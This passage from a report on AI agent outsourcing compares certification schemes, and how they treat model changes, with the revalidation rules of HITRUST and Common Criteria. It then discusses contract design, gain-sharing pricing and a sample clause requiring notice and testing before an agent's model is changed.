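UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, now also certifies AI products. Under UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), the certificate is valid for three years, and UL continues to check that the customer has adequate processes for keeping the product in line with its requirements. Changes to the product can lead to suspension, according to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*, a trade article on the standard behind the certificate.

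### When the model changes

| Scheme | What it covers | Who examines it | How often | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | An outside certification body | Every three years, with surveillance audits in between | None by itself |
| World Economic Forum profile | One agent in one workflow | The organisation's own deployment and risk owners | On the organisation's schedule, and after certain changes or incidents | The organisation assesses it and may have to authorise the agent again |
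| AIUC-1 | A specific agent system | Accredited auditors and AIUC | Audit every year, tests at least every three months | The operator reviews and tests it under its own rules |
| UL's AI safety certificate | A product | UL | Every three years, with surveillance in between | May lead to suspension |

Under AIUC-1, the operator lists the changes that need formal approval, names someone responsible for each, and tests them before using them. An agent could then run on a new model for up to three months before an outsider tests it again. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board goes further than its published requirements by listing a change of model first among the events that should prompt a new assessment, although assessors could limit the new assessment to whatever the change affects. The security organisation HITRUST has a more definite rule, which requires an organisation to document,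 test and approve every new model version before using it.

Some ordinary technology is certified under stricter rules. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, certifies a particular version of a product. CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1 unless a separate procedure extends it. Applying this rule to agents would keep certificates accurate, but it would also give operators a reason to delay improvements and security fixes until examiners had reviewed them.

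The looser rules have the opposite fault, since a valid certificate may rest on tests of a model that the operator no longer uses. Certificates that official assessors issue under the EU's AI Act may last even longer, for four or five years depending on the type of system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44*. A client can reduce the problem by following Zeltser's advice to ask which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. It should also ask what has changed since then.

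### Adapting old contracts or writing new ones

Lawyers and advisers disagree about how much outsourcing contracts need to change. Mottau and McNamara think clients can revise familiar terms. Audit rights would extend to the agent's decisions, service levels would rise as the agent improves, and the termination clause would settle who owns the agent and whether the client can take it when the contract ends.

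Price is harder to adapt. Because agents reduce the hours people work, the two lawyers see growing interest in gain sharing, in which client and provider divide the savings. They warn that either side may exploit a badly written formula. If the provider received half of every euro saved on checking, for example, it would profit from an agent that checked less. Some providers also want clients to pay redundancy costs for provider staff whom agents replace during the contract.

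ISG's *Outsourcing in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that traditional contracts have reached their limit because they assume the client can describe the future service in enough detail at the start. According to ISG, new models, agents and regulations arrive too quickly for that, so contracts should rely more on principles for making decisions together. ISG also argues that too many detailed rules encourage clients to hide behind the contract and providers to do the minimum. The firm advises on such contracts and sells a pricing method that links the fee to how independently the AI works, so it benefits if clients agree that old contracts are inadequate.

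The two positions are closer than they look. ISG would keep precise rules for security, privacy, audits and liability, and Mottau and McNamara expect continuous improvement. The theory of incomplete contracts supports both positions, because it implies that leaving some gaps is sensible when the client and provider expect to learn more later. It also implies that the first contract sets the terms on which they will bargain. A client that signs a few agreeable principles and then becomes dependent on the provider's agent may have little power when it asks for a change.

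For the invoices, what changes quickly is mostly the method. A new model does not alter the rule that price and quantity must match, or the number of wrong approvals the manufacturer will tolerate. Those can stay in precise terms. The contract can leave the choice of model open and specify how to change it:

> The provider must tell the client at least 14 days before it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools. It must first run the new version on past invoices the client has chosen, and report every decision that differs from the old version's. The client may refuse the change if the new version makes more wrong approvals. The provider must keep the old version available for 30 days after the change.

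The clause still doesn't cover every case. An urgent security fix can't wait 14 days, and a provider can't keep the old version running if the model's supplier withdraws it. The manufacturer could add an exception for each, but other cases will arise that neither side has thought of. For those, the contract should at least name the person who decides whether the agent keeps working in the meantime.
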